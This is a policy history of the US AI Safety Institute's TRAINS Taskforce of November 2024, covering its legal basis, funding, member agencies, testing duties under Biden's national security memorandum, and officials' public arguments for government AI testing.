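# The founding of the TRAINS Taskforce by the US AI Safety Institute, November 2024

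## The US AI Safety Institute and the memorandum that preceded the taskforce

The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce was a group of US federal agencies set up to jointly test advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. AISI chaired the taskforce. The other members, TIME reported that week, came from far larger bodies: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services.

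When the taskforce began, AISI was a year old and had access to some companies' unreleased models. A presidential directive issued less than a month earlier had divided the work of testing such models among federal agencies.

### Origins, and access to models

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order on the safe development and use of AI, which the Federal Register published two days later as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Much of the work fell to the U.S. Department of Commerce, whose *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* describes its share as a mix of standards, evaluation, reporting requirements and voluntary measures. An executive order directs the president's own agencies and lasts only as long as presidents keep it, and Trump had pledged to repeal this one. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive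 Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

In the same week, the British government, which had just announced its own AI safety institute, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended, and the administration used the occasion to promise an American counterpart. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It would develop standards for testing AI models, give researchers environments for testing them, and lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced ones.

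None of this gave the institute power over companies. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich (2025) told an audience of AI safety researchers that the institute made no laws or regulations and existed to inform the policymakers who might. Reich is a Stanford political philosopher who worked at AISI from April 2024 to January 2025. He said the staff were also "at pains" to deny that they certified models as safe, because they ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and could say nothing about ordinary uses of AI.

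The institute relied on developers' consent to get access to their models. In July 2023 the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies. According to Reich, these included letting the government test new models before release, chiefly for what they might contribute to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or to cyberattacks. This is called pre-deployment testing, and it is voluntary when the developer has no legal duty to submit a model. Reich was not involved in the negotiations but doubted that they were hard. A company that lets a government body examine its models can credibly claim that it is not the only judge of its own work, and it may be better protected from liability if something goes wrong.

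On 29 August 2024 AISI put the arrangement in writing with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with each company, giving the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. AISI would suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that withdrew faced no obvious penalty. Reich knew of none that had done so by the time he left.

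Commerce did have one compulsory tool, separate from these agreements. It was using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists what they had to report: the results of their own safety tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned. The duty did not require developers to give government scientists access to their models, so AISI had to ask for it.

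### Money and legal standing

Accounts of AISI's funding appear to conflict. Reich said it "never was congressionally authorized or funded" and ran on "couch change" from the Commerce budget. Yet in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, March 2024), two Republican and two Democratic senators praised Congress for including $10 million in "initial funding" for the institute. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented the money as a down payment on carrying out Biden's order.

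The explanatory statement for the 2024 spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), gives NIST $1.46 billion in total. For the institute, it states that "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available". "Within" means that NIST had to fund the institute from money it was already getting. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could spend less. Congress had named the institute and permitted spending on it, but had not given it a separate budget.

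Congress normally authorises a programme, setting out its powers, in one law and funds it through another. It had passed no authorising law for AISI, so Reich was right on that point. His "never funded" is an overstatement if taken literally, but fair if it means that AISI had no money of its own. He seems to have meant the latter, since he was contrasting AISI with the CHIPS Act, the semiconductor subsidy law that had given the same department a sizeable new team.

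A second $10 million, which Reich did not mention, came in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the award by the lack of a standard way for agencies to evaluate AI systems before using them. A board of government IT officials oversees the fund, so this award did not require Congress to vote on AISI either.

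NIST had wanted much more, and in March 2024 it asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), a letter from groups lobbying for the agency's budget. A year later Congress extended the 2024 funding structure to the end of September 2025.

The office was correspondingly small. Reich thought he was about the fifth person it hired, and he estimated that 20 to 25 people attended a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. He considered one of his main qualifications to be that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford had lent him. Because no statute had established the institute, the department that created it could also rename, redirect or close it by its own decision.

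### What AISI could already test

On 19 November 2024, the day before the taskforce was announced, NIST published the best public evidence of what this office could do. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives selected results from tests that AISI and the British institute ran on the model before Anthropic released it on 22 October. It was the first time the two had shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the testing.

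The institutes tested the model's biological, cyber, and software and AI development capabilities, and how well its safeguards worked. They asked the model questions and had it use software tools to carry out tasks as an agent in a virtual environment. Scientific experts examined its behaviour in more detail. The institutes also red-teamed the model, deliberately probing it for harmful capabilities or weak safeguards. They compared it with its previous version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Much of the testing relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models' scores.

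The upgraded model was not a dramatic improvement. It solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private, and found a clearer gain at the "apprentice" level of difficulty, 36% against 29%. On a US test of how far an agent could improve machine-learning models, Claude averaged 57% and the next-best model 48%, with 100% representing the best human result. With access to specialised software, Claude sometimes answered biology questions better than human experts; the British institute did not publish its biology results. Both institutes found that people could routinely get around the versions of the safeguards they tested, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

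NIST called the findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources. The two institutes' own staff ran the tests, and the published account describes no classified testing, which uses secret threat information or facilities and is open only to cleared staff. This leaves a gap, because judging whether a model knows something useful about nuclear weapons requires people who may not discuss the correct answers in public, and those people work elsewhere in the government.

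### Section 3.3 of the memorandum

Biden had addressed that gap on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which his 2023 order had called for. Section 3.3 divides responsibility for testing "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose AI systems near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments.

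The memorandum makes AISI the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It also directs the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability to lead the unclassified part of pre-deployment testing. That part covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the autonomy of AI systems. Where appropriate, it also covers privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, a wider range than the security risks that officials stressed in November. AISI is not responsible for judging whether an AI system is fit for the government's own national security use. Agencies that want to use a system for that purpose must evaluate it themselves.

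The memorandum directed AISI to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. AISI was also to issue guidance for developers on measuring and managing risks, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI was responsible for telling the developer.

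The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons agency. The department was to seek to be able to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological dangers. This included having facilities for classified and unclassified work and a secure way to move companies' models into them. Once the department received a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish an initial evaluation. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might make them more capable, because a determined adversary could make such changes too.

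The memorandum gave the classified cyber work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and secures sensitive government systems. The NSA's AI Security Center was to develop rapid tests of how much the misuse of a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this among AISI's tasks, but the memorandum itself assigns it to the NSA, in coordination with AISI.

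The government was further from running classified tests on chemical and biological weapons. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and AISI, consulting the Defense Department, first had to write a roadmap for them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) notes that the roadmap had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the evaluations for offensive weapons development. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, and Energy would start a pilot project with facilities for classified tests.

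The memorandum requires every agency that conducts or funds safety tests of AI systems to share the results with AISI within 30 days of completing them, subject to the usual protections for classified information. A senior official told CSIS that the memorandum was "a formal charter" for the institute, and the U.S. Department of Commerce described AISI as the "center of the whole-of-government approach" to testing. The department's description slightly overstates AISI's role, because the institute was the central point for results and for dealings with companies but did not direct the classified work. The memorandum also provided no funding, since it applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

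The published text of the memorandum does not mention TRAINS or any other taskforce for testing. It directs agencies to act "in coordination with" AISI or "in consultation with" one another, and leaves the form of that coordination open. Elsewhere it sets up a working group on buying AI and an AI National Security Coordination Group, which the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to chair jointly. The Coordination Group dealt with the government's own use of AI in national security systems, and Commerce was not among its eleven named agencies, so it was not TRAINS under an earlier name. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the absence of a testing taskforce can be established only for the public text. A standing group was a natural next step with so many agencies sharing duties and a 30-day reporting rule, but on this evidence it was a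 choice about how to carry out the memorandum rather than a requirement.

The memorandum counts its deadlines in days from 24 October 2024. For the main testing tasks they work out as follows.

| Days allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA to have classified cyber testing ready; Energy to seek the same for nuclear and radiological testing |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI to pursue tests of two frontier models and issue its guidance and benchmarks; Energy to complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
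| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to finish the roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | AISI and Energy to send their first reports to the president; Energy to start its chemical and biological pilot project |

The earliest of these deadlines fell 32 days after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the last fell six months into his term. Biden had set the deadlines, but the reports would go to Trump unless agencies finished early. AISI's work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it no obvious head start on the two-model target, because Anthropic had released that model two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

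## The announcement of 20 November 2024: documents, members and timing

AISI announced the TRAINS Taskforce 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum. The main record of the launch is a short press release, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Department of Energy (2024) posted the same text under the same title and added the names of the national laboratories taking part. NIST's copy now has a note near the top about events in 2025 and 2026, so the other two are more reliable for the original wording.

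According to the release, the taskforce, chaired by AISI, would help agencies "identify, measure, and manage" the implications of fast-moving AI for national security and public safety. Commerce presented this as carrying out the "whole-of-government approach to AI safety" that the memorandum had directed. That describes the purpose fairly, although the memorandum's public text did not call for a taskforce.

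### The members and what they could contribute

Five departments took part, including Commerce. The release's subheading lists the NSA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) alongside whole departments, although the NSA is part of Defense and NIH is part of Health and Human Services. Defense also brought in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the military's adoption of AI. The only Homeland Security component named was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

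The Energy Department had the largest contingent, with ten of its 17 national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

Each member was to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but the release does not specify which member would provide what. Other documents give much of this detail for Energy. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes large computing systems at Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, all four of which joined TRAINS. In an agreement with Commerce from the summer of 2024, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Energy promised its "best effort" to meet Commerce's requests for time on such machines and offered to share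 information about classified testing facilities with Commerce staff who had security clearances and a need to know. This help mattered to AISI, which had cited limited time and resources when it published its Claude results the day before the launch.

In late December, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, named two representatives (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, led the AI literacy group at the laboratory's AI centre, and Nathan Hodas led its investment in generative AI. Judging by these descriptions, the laboratory sent people who knew AI rather than weapons specialists, but the other nine laboratories may have chosen differently.

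Shortly after the launch, two CISA officials, Spring and Bawa, wrote in *AI Red Teaming* that the agency was a founding member and would help build evaluation methods and benchmarks that fit with existing security testing. It would draw on the staff who already scan organisations' systems for vulnerabilities. Spring and Bawa argued that AI is software, and that engineers have decades of experience in testing software that is unpredictable or dangerous. Their example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. They concluded that testing AI needed some adaptation of established methods but no "drastically different approach".

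The argument is strongest for faults and security holes in an AI system. It applies less clearly to TRAINS's central question of whether a model that works as intended could help someone build a weapon.

The remaining members' likely contributions can only be inferred from their existing duties. The memorandum had assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA, so its role is fairly clear. The Pentagon's AI office had not been assigned a role in testing private companies' models and presumably offered knowledge of military uses. NIH, the government's main medical research agency, could supply biologists. The White House had asked NIH's parent department to support AI tools for biosecurity, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, but had not given it a named role in testing models.

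The initial list of members did not include the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Science Foundation or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, although the memorandum had told all three to prioritise research on AI safety. Commerce expected the membership to grow.

### The risks and the planned work

The release lists five areas of risk: nuclear and radiological dangers, chemical and biological ones, cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and "conventional military capabilities". It then adds "and more".

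The announcement's most notable omission from the memorandum's list of risks for AISI to test is the autonomy of AI systems. The memorandum had told AISI to examine whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models that could. The summer agreement with Energy had gone further and included "loss of control" among the threats that Commerce would evaluate. AISI had not dropped the subject, since it had just published results on how well Claude could do AI development work, and the announcement's phrase "and more" could include it. But the announcement presented the danger mainly as adversaries misusing American technology.

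The release does not define "conventional military capabilities". The phrase probably refers to help that a model might give an adversary with non-nuclear weapons or operations. It is unlikely to mean testing models for the Pentagon's own use, because the memorandum left that testing to the agencies that wanted to use the models.

The members promised to work together on new evaluation methods and benchmarks, national security risk assessments, and red-teaming exercises. These activities depend on one another. A benchmark can show that a model answers 80% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but someone with threat information has to judge whether those answers would help an attacker who already has a textbook and an internet connection. Red-teaming can uncover abilities that a fixed set of questions misses.

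The announcement does not specify whether this work would happen before or after companies released their models. Two members understood it to include testing before release. CISA's officials listed TRAINS under their work on pre-deployment testing, and Baweja spoke of evaluating models "before they are deployed".

### Nuclear risk under an AISI chair

The division of labour is best documented for nuclear risk, where AISI had the least authority because the memorandum had given authority to the Department of Energy. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) confirmed that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government.

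The summer agreement had already made Commerce responsible for negotiating with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. Energy would lead both the classified and the unclassified nuclear evaluations, and could brief Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know on classified conclusions.

Together, the two documents imply the following sequence. AISI asks a developer for access to a model, and the developer agrees. The model moves to an Energy facility with the right level of security, where specialists run automated tests and probe it by hand. Energy has 30 days to finish its initial evaluation and a further 30 to share the results with AISI. If the findings are serious, AISI takes them to the developer.

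The launch papers do not describe what the taskforce added to this sequence, so its role has to be inferred. As chair, AISI could presumably put a model on the agenda, get several agencies to test the same version and compare their findings. Nothing in the release allowed it to order NNSA to run a test, or to see a classified result without the usual clearance. NIST (2026) later described the taskforce as a group of experts through which evaluators across government regularly gave feedback, which is consistent with this reading.

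The two 30-day periods add up to 60 days, so unless the Department of Energy finished early, AISI might learn of a nuclear problem only after the developer had released the model.

The clearest example of the work that TRAINS was meant to coordinate began as a direct arrangement between Anthropic and NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), published six days before the launch, reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, four months before Anthropic signed its agreement with AISI. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic later wrote that after a year of this testing, it and NNSA began to develop safeguards together.

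### The timing

| Date | Event | Days from the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2024 | Commerce signs its agreement with Energy | 90 before |
| 18 September 2024 | Commerce and State announce the dates of the San Francisco convening | 63 before |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs the memorandum | 27 before |
| 30 October 2024 | Energy and Commerce make their agreement public | 21 before |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | 15 before |
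| 20 November 2024 | AISI announces TRAINS; the convening opens | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | 61 after |
| 21 February 2025 | The memorandum's first testing deadlines | 93 after |

The dates give only limited support to the idea that the taskforce was launched between the election and the inauguration to establish it before the next president arrived. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) shows that the date and place of the convening were public 48 days before the vote, so the election result cannot explain the convening's timing.

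The cooperation behind the taskforce also predated the announcement. Energy and Commerce had planned to publicise their agreement within 30 days of signing it, but took 69. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) appeared six days after Biden's memorandum and described the partnership as part of the same government-wide approach. The departments may have been waiting for Biden to sign.

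The election might still have influenced the decision to announce TRAINS in November instead of a few months later, though the launch papers do not mention the election. The NSA and the Department of Energy also had an ordinary reason to move quickly, because their first deadlines were only three months away.

Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day in office (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This did not by itself abolish TRAINS, because the release had based the taskforce on a separate document, the memorandum.

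### A domestic taskforce at an international meeting

The Commerce and State Departments jointly hosted the convening, which was the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and AISI was its first chair. Officials and outside experts met for two days to discuss three technical topics: the risks of synthetic content (images, text and other material made by AI), the testing of foundation models (general-purpose AI models), and risk assessments for advanced systems.

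The official fact sheet for the convening, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, has five numbered items. The first four concern the Network: a mission statement, research funding, a joint test and a statement on risk assessment. The fifth is TRAINS. The summary at the top mentions the first four items but not TRAINS.

The research money was for work on synthetic content, and none of it was for TRAINS. The total of "more than $11 million" depends on how multi-year pledges are counted. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The contributions add up to about $11.3 million if only one year of each is counted, and to $16.7 million with South Korea's full pledge. The American share was $3.8 million from the foreign aid agency USAID for safe and responsible AI in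 its partner countries, including work on synthetic content.

In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made freely available. They used public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages, which did not test for weapons or cyberattack risks either. Their report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, is about method. The institutes acknowledged that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for current models.

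The three institutes' scores on the mathematics questions at first differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore's the lowest at 89.9%. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it produce. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. On reading comprehension, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test and 73.3 in the British team's, largely because the Americans had put more effort into their instructions to the model.

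These results suggested that the TRAINS agencies would need to agree on their methods before testing. Three institutes that met weekly had still reached different results on school arithmetic, and the TRAINS agencies would be testing for weapons risks in separate and partly secret facilities.

Neither the release nor the fact sheet explains why AISI announced a domestic security body at this event. The release says only that the announcement "comes as" the United States is about to host the convening. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the announcement and the convening fell on the same day but drew no other connection between them.

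The other papers contain some weak links between TRAINS and the network. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to share results from members' domestic evaluations "as appropriate", and TRAINS might produce such results. The Energy–Commerce agreement also made Commerce responsible for connecting Energy with foreign governments and outside evaluators, so a foreign institute that wanted to work with an American weapons laboratory could have gone through AISI. But the launch papers give foreign institutes no part in TRAINS, and much of its work would be too secret to share widely. The most likely explanation for the timing is convenience, since AISI chaired both groups and the convening was already going to attract attention to its work.

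### What the launch papers leave out

TRAINS had no public document comparable to the Energy–Commerce agreement, which is six pages long. The agreement names a coordinator on each side, Helena Fu at Energy and Elizabeth Kelly at AISI, who were to meet at least once a year. It lasts five years, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. It creates no legal obligations and provides no money, so each side pays its own costs.

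AISI published no such charter for TRAINS with the announcement. The launch papers give no budget or staff numbers and do not name the people who would represent each agency. They also do not specify how often the group would meet, how it would settle disagreements, or which model it would test first and when.

The documents also give the taskforce no power over developers. It had no stated right to demand a model, delay its release or require a fix, so its access still depended on companies' consent. AISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the press release does not explain whether AISI could share those companies' unreleased models with the other members or whether each agency would need its own permission.

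There were no rules on publishing results either. AISI had released detailed scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the day before. Anthropic, however, had declined to disclose what NNSA found when it tested Claude for nuclear risks, citing the sensitivity of the work. The company planned to share those findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

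## How Raimondo, Kelly and institute staff explained the work

The people in charge said very little in public about TRAINS itself. The press release quotes only one official, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who called the taskforce "an important step to unite our federal resources" and said AISI would bring together national security and AI expertise from across the government. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) also quoted her statement and included no other official comment.

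Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, made no known public statement about TRAINS, although her office chaired the taskforce. She discussed Biden's memorandum on an EqualAI podcast episode, *Elizabeth Kelly (AISI)*, about a week after he signed it, but AISI had not yet announced the taskforce. Her comments about AISI's work with other agencies, most of them made before the launch, are the best guide to her view.

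### Kelly's case for government testing

Kelly became AISI's first director in February 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024) and left a year later (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is a lawyer and was one of the lead drafters of Biden's 2023 order on AI (TIME, *Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024). According to her official biography (NIST, *Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024), she had worked at the White House National Economic Council and at a financial technology start-up. As director, she was also responsible for coordinating with other AI programmes across the government.

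Kelly gave her fullest account of the institute on 31 July 2024, in an interview that CSIS published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government needed its own testers when companies already wanted their products to be safe. She replied that AI was developing quickly and the stakes were very high. Dealing with risks to national security and public safety was "a pretty core government function", she said, and the government had expertise to offer the companies. She also wanted a common standard, because companies, research institutes and non-profits were each producing their own.

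As examples of that expertise, Kelly said the defence and intelligence agencies knew about cyberattacks, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Energy knew about biological risks. Those three departments and the Department of Defense joined Commerce in TRAINS almost four months later. Kelly was describing how AISI already worked, but her reasoning also fits the taskforce closely.

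In December 2024, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* that employees of AI companies had told him their companies knew little about where AI and biology meet, and that they would welcome help from experts at the Departments of Energy and Defense. He also said the government needed to catch up because private companies were funding frontier AI, whereas the Pentagon had funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space and the internet, and so had understood those technologies from the start.

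Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at AISI, said in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025) that many independent researchers could not afford the computing power for thorough safety research, whereas the government had money and resources. AISI itself had little money and few resources.

At the San Francisco convening, Kelly called "close collaboration with our global partners" one of the most important ways to advance AI safety and innovation, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. She was arguing for the Network, not for TRAINS. In her July interview, she explained that she hoped collaboration would keep institutes from duplicating one another's work, and that similar tests in different countries would put fewer obstacles in companies' way.

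### Raimondo's argument from safety to innovation

Raimondo gave the main speech at the convening on the day AISI announced TRAINS, but her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, does not mention the taskforce. The speech covered a much wider range of subjects than the press release, including mass unemployment, sexual deepfakes, cancer drugs, teachers' paperwork and the possibility of human extinction.

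Raimondo's main reply to the complaint that safety work slows technology down was quoted by O'Brien and Ortutay (2024) in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." According to TIME, she called this a "virtuous cycle". Kelly had used almost the same words in July, August and September, and Knight remembered Raimondo repeating them "all the time". This was AISI's standard argument for its own existence, and Raimondo did not adapt it to the new taskforce.

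The officials supported the argument with comparisons rather than data. Buchanan said that trains became faster as well as safer once railway companies and the government agreed on safety standards. Kelly cited aircraft safety, though she acknowledged that aviation rules, unlike AISI's guidance, were mandatory.

The argument also doesn't fit TRAINS well. People's trust in a chatbot probably depends a good deal on whether it answers accurately and protects their privacy, and TRAINS was going to test for neither. Some of its results would also be secret, and those could hardly reassure the public. A more cautious version of the argument works better. Kelly told CSIS that a serious failure could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation, and Knight said that no developer wanted the backlash from releasing a model that caused a disaster. On that view, security testing protects the industry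 by making a disaster less likely, even if the public never hears about the tests.

In its press release, the Department of Commerce also said the taskforce was meant to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Raimondo said at the convening that the United States had the greatest AI companies and therefore "an obligation to lead in the work of AI safety".

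Preventing misuse is the reason that best matches what TRAINS was set up to do, but testing can only reveal a dangerous capability. To keep that capability from an adversary, the developer would have to strengthen the model's safeguards or hold back its release, and whether to do either remained the developer's decision.

### Certification without a regulator

In one line of her speech, Raimondo seemed to promise more than AISI could deliver. Directly after a sentence about what governments need to know, the prepared text reads, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Requiring certification before release would be a substantial regulation, yet a few paragraphs later she described AISI as a scientific body, "not a regulator", and argued that its work would help the industry avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

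Government Technology's quotation from the event has "you" in place of "we". The change might have shifted the duty from governments to developers, or Raimondo might have meant "anyone" by "you".

Other officials were clearer that the institute could not impose rules. In August 2024, an audience member at a Washington AI Network (2024) event asked Kelly whether the government might one day certify models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. She replied that AISI was "not a regulator" but "a voluntary organization", and that it was hard to know where things would go in the next 18 months. Buchanan said in December that there was "no binding anything" from the institute.

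Reich recalled that AISI's staff denied certifying any models. He had often worried that people would still come to see the institute as a certification agency, because companies benefited from its tests.

The institute also faced a scientific obstacle. Three weeks after the convening, Kelly said it was hard to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Dastin, Li and Hu (2024), *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux*). Knight doubted that tests of a general-purpose model could ever guarantee safety in later use, because so much depends on who uses it and for what. The institute could therefore report that a model had failed a particular test, but it had no sound basis for declaring a model safe.

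Raimondo's remark was far from actual practice, as the case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. AISI had just reported that people could routinely get around the safeguards it tested on that model, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Raimondo mentioned the test in her speech as a sign of progress and did not suggest that Anthropic should withdraw the model. Her remark is best understood as an opinion about how developers should behave. Making it a rule would have required a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing at the same event.

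### Whether the election produced the security emphasis

AISI announced a national security taskforce 15 days after Trump's victory, so officials may have been recasting AI safety in terms a Republican administration would accept.

The dates count against this as an explanation of AISI's main work. In July, Kelly had called security a core function of government. The White House memorandum that gave AISI its role in security testing was published 12 days before the election and carried out an instruction from October 2023. The day after it came out, the law firm Fenwick described the "coronation" of AISI as the government's main contact for AI developers, in *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024).

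Knight's recollection is consistent with this. She joined AISI early and said there was "real focus on national security and public safety risks" in its first mandate. In practice this meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI models to develop other models in harmful ways. She thought the word "safety" in the institute's name was misleading. But Knight was speaking in 2025, when anyone who wanted the institute to survive had a reason to stress continuity. The July interview and the memorandum are better evidence because they predate the election.

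Officials do seem to have talked less about other subjects by November. In August Kelly told the Washington AI Network audience that AISI took "a broad view of safety", including privacy, bias, discrimination and sexual images made with AI. She gave TIME a similar answer in September. By 20 November Raimondo was saying that the institute had been "laser focused on one question", how to root out risks to national security and public safety. That was an exaggeration even then, because the research money announced for the convening was for work on synthetic content.

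In her statement to Axios that week, Kelly also mentioned only public safety and national security. She added that members of Congress from both parties had voted to fund AISI and supported a bill to authorise it formally (Axios' *AI's global safety dance*). This was true but made the support sound stronger than it was, because Congress had only let NIST spend some of its existing money on the institute, and the bill had not become law.

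The election clearly affected how the organisers presented the convening. According to Axios, they "took pains" to stress that their work was bipartisan, and they played video messages from congressional leaders of both parties. Raimondo told the audience that politics was on everybody's mind and that she did not care which party anyone belonged to. She said that dangerous AI was in no party's interest.

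But Kelly had tried this approach before the vote. When reporters asked her in August and September what a change of president would mean for AISI, she answered both times that Americans of all parties wanted to prevent threats to national security and public safety. She may have been preparing for either result. Most likely, security was part of AISI's work from the beginning, and officials talked about it more, and about bias and privacy less, as a Trump presidency became possible and then certain.

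Allen suggested to Buchanan that the memorandum and the 2023 order read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan denied any change of direction, saying that the same people wrote both and that he considered them consistent. He conceded that the earlier order contained "not a ton" on national security.

### Security as a political strategy

Reich traced the emphasis on security to long before the election. In March 2025, he told an audience of AI safety researchers that the people most worried about advanced AI in the mid-2010s belonged largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then fund it. They talked about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Reich has friends in the movement but considered this "not especially politically savvy".

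Later, as Reich described it, advocates began to speak of "catastrophic" risk instead and built demonstrations of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. A security official who knew little about AI, and would have had no patience with talk of human extinction, could see at once why such a demonstration mattered. "And it worked," Reich said. Once advocates had won attention this way, later work tended to take the same approach.

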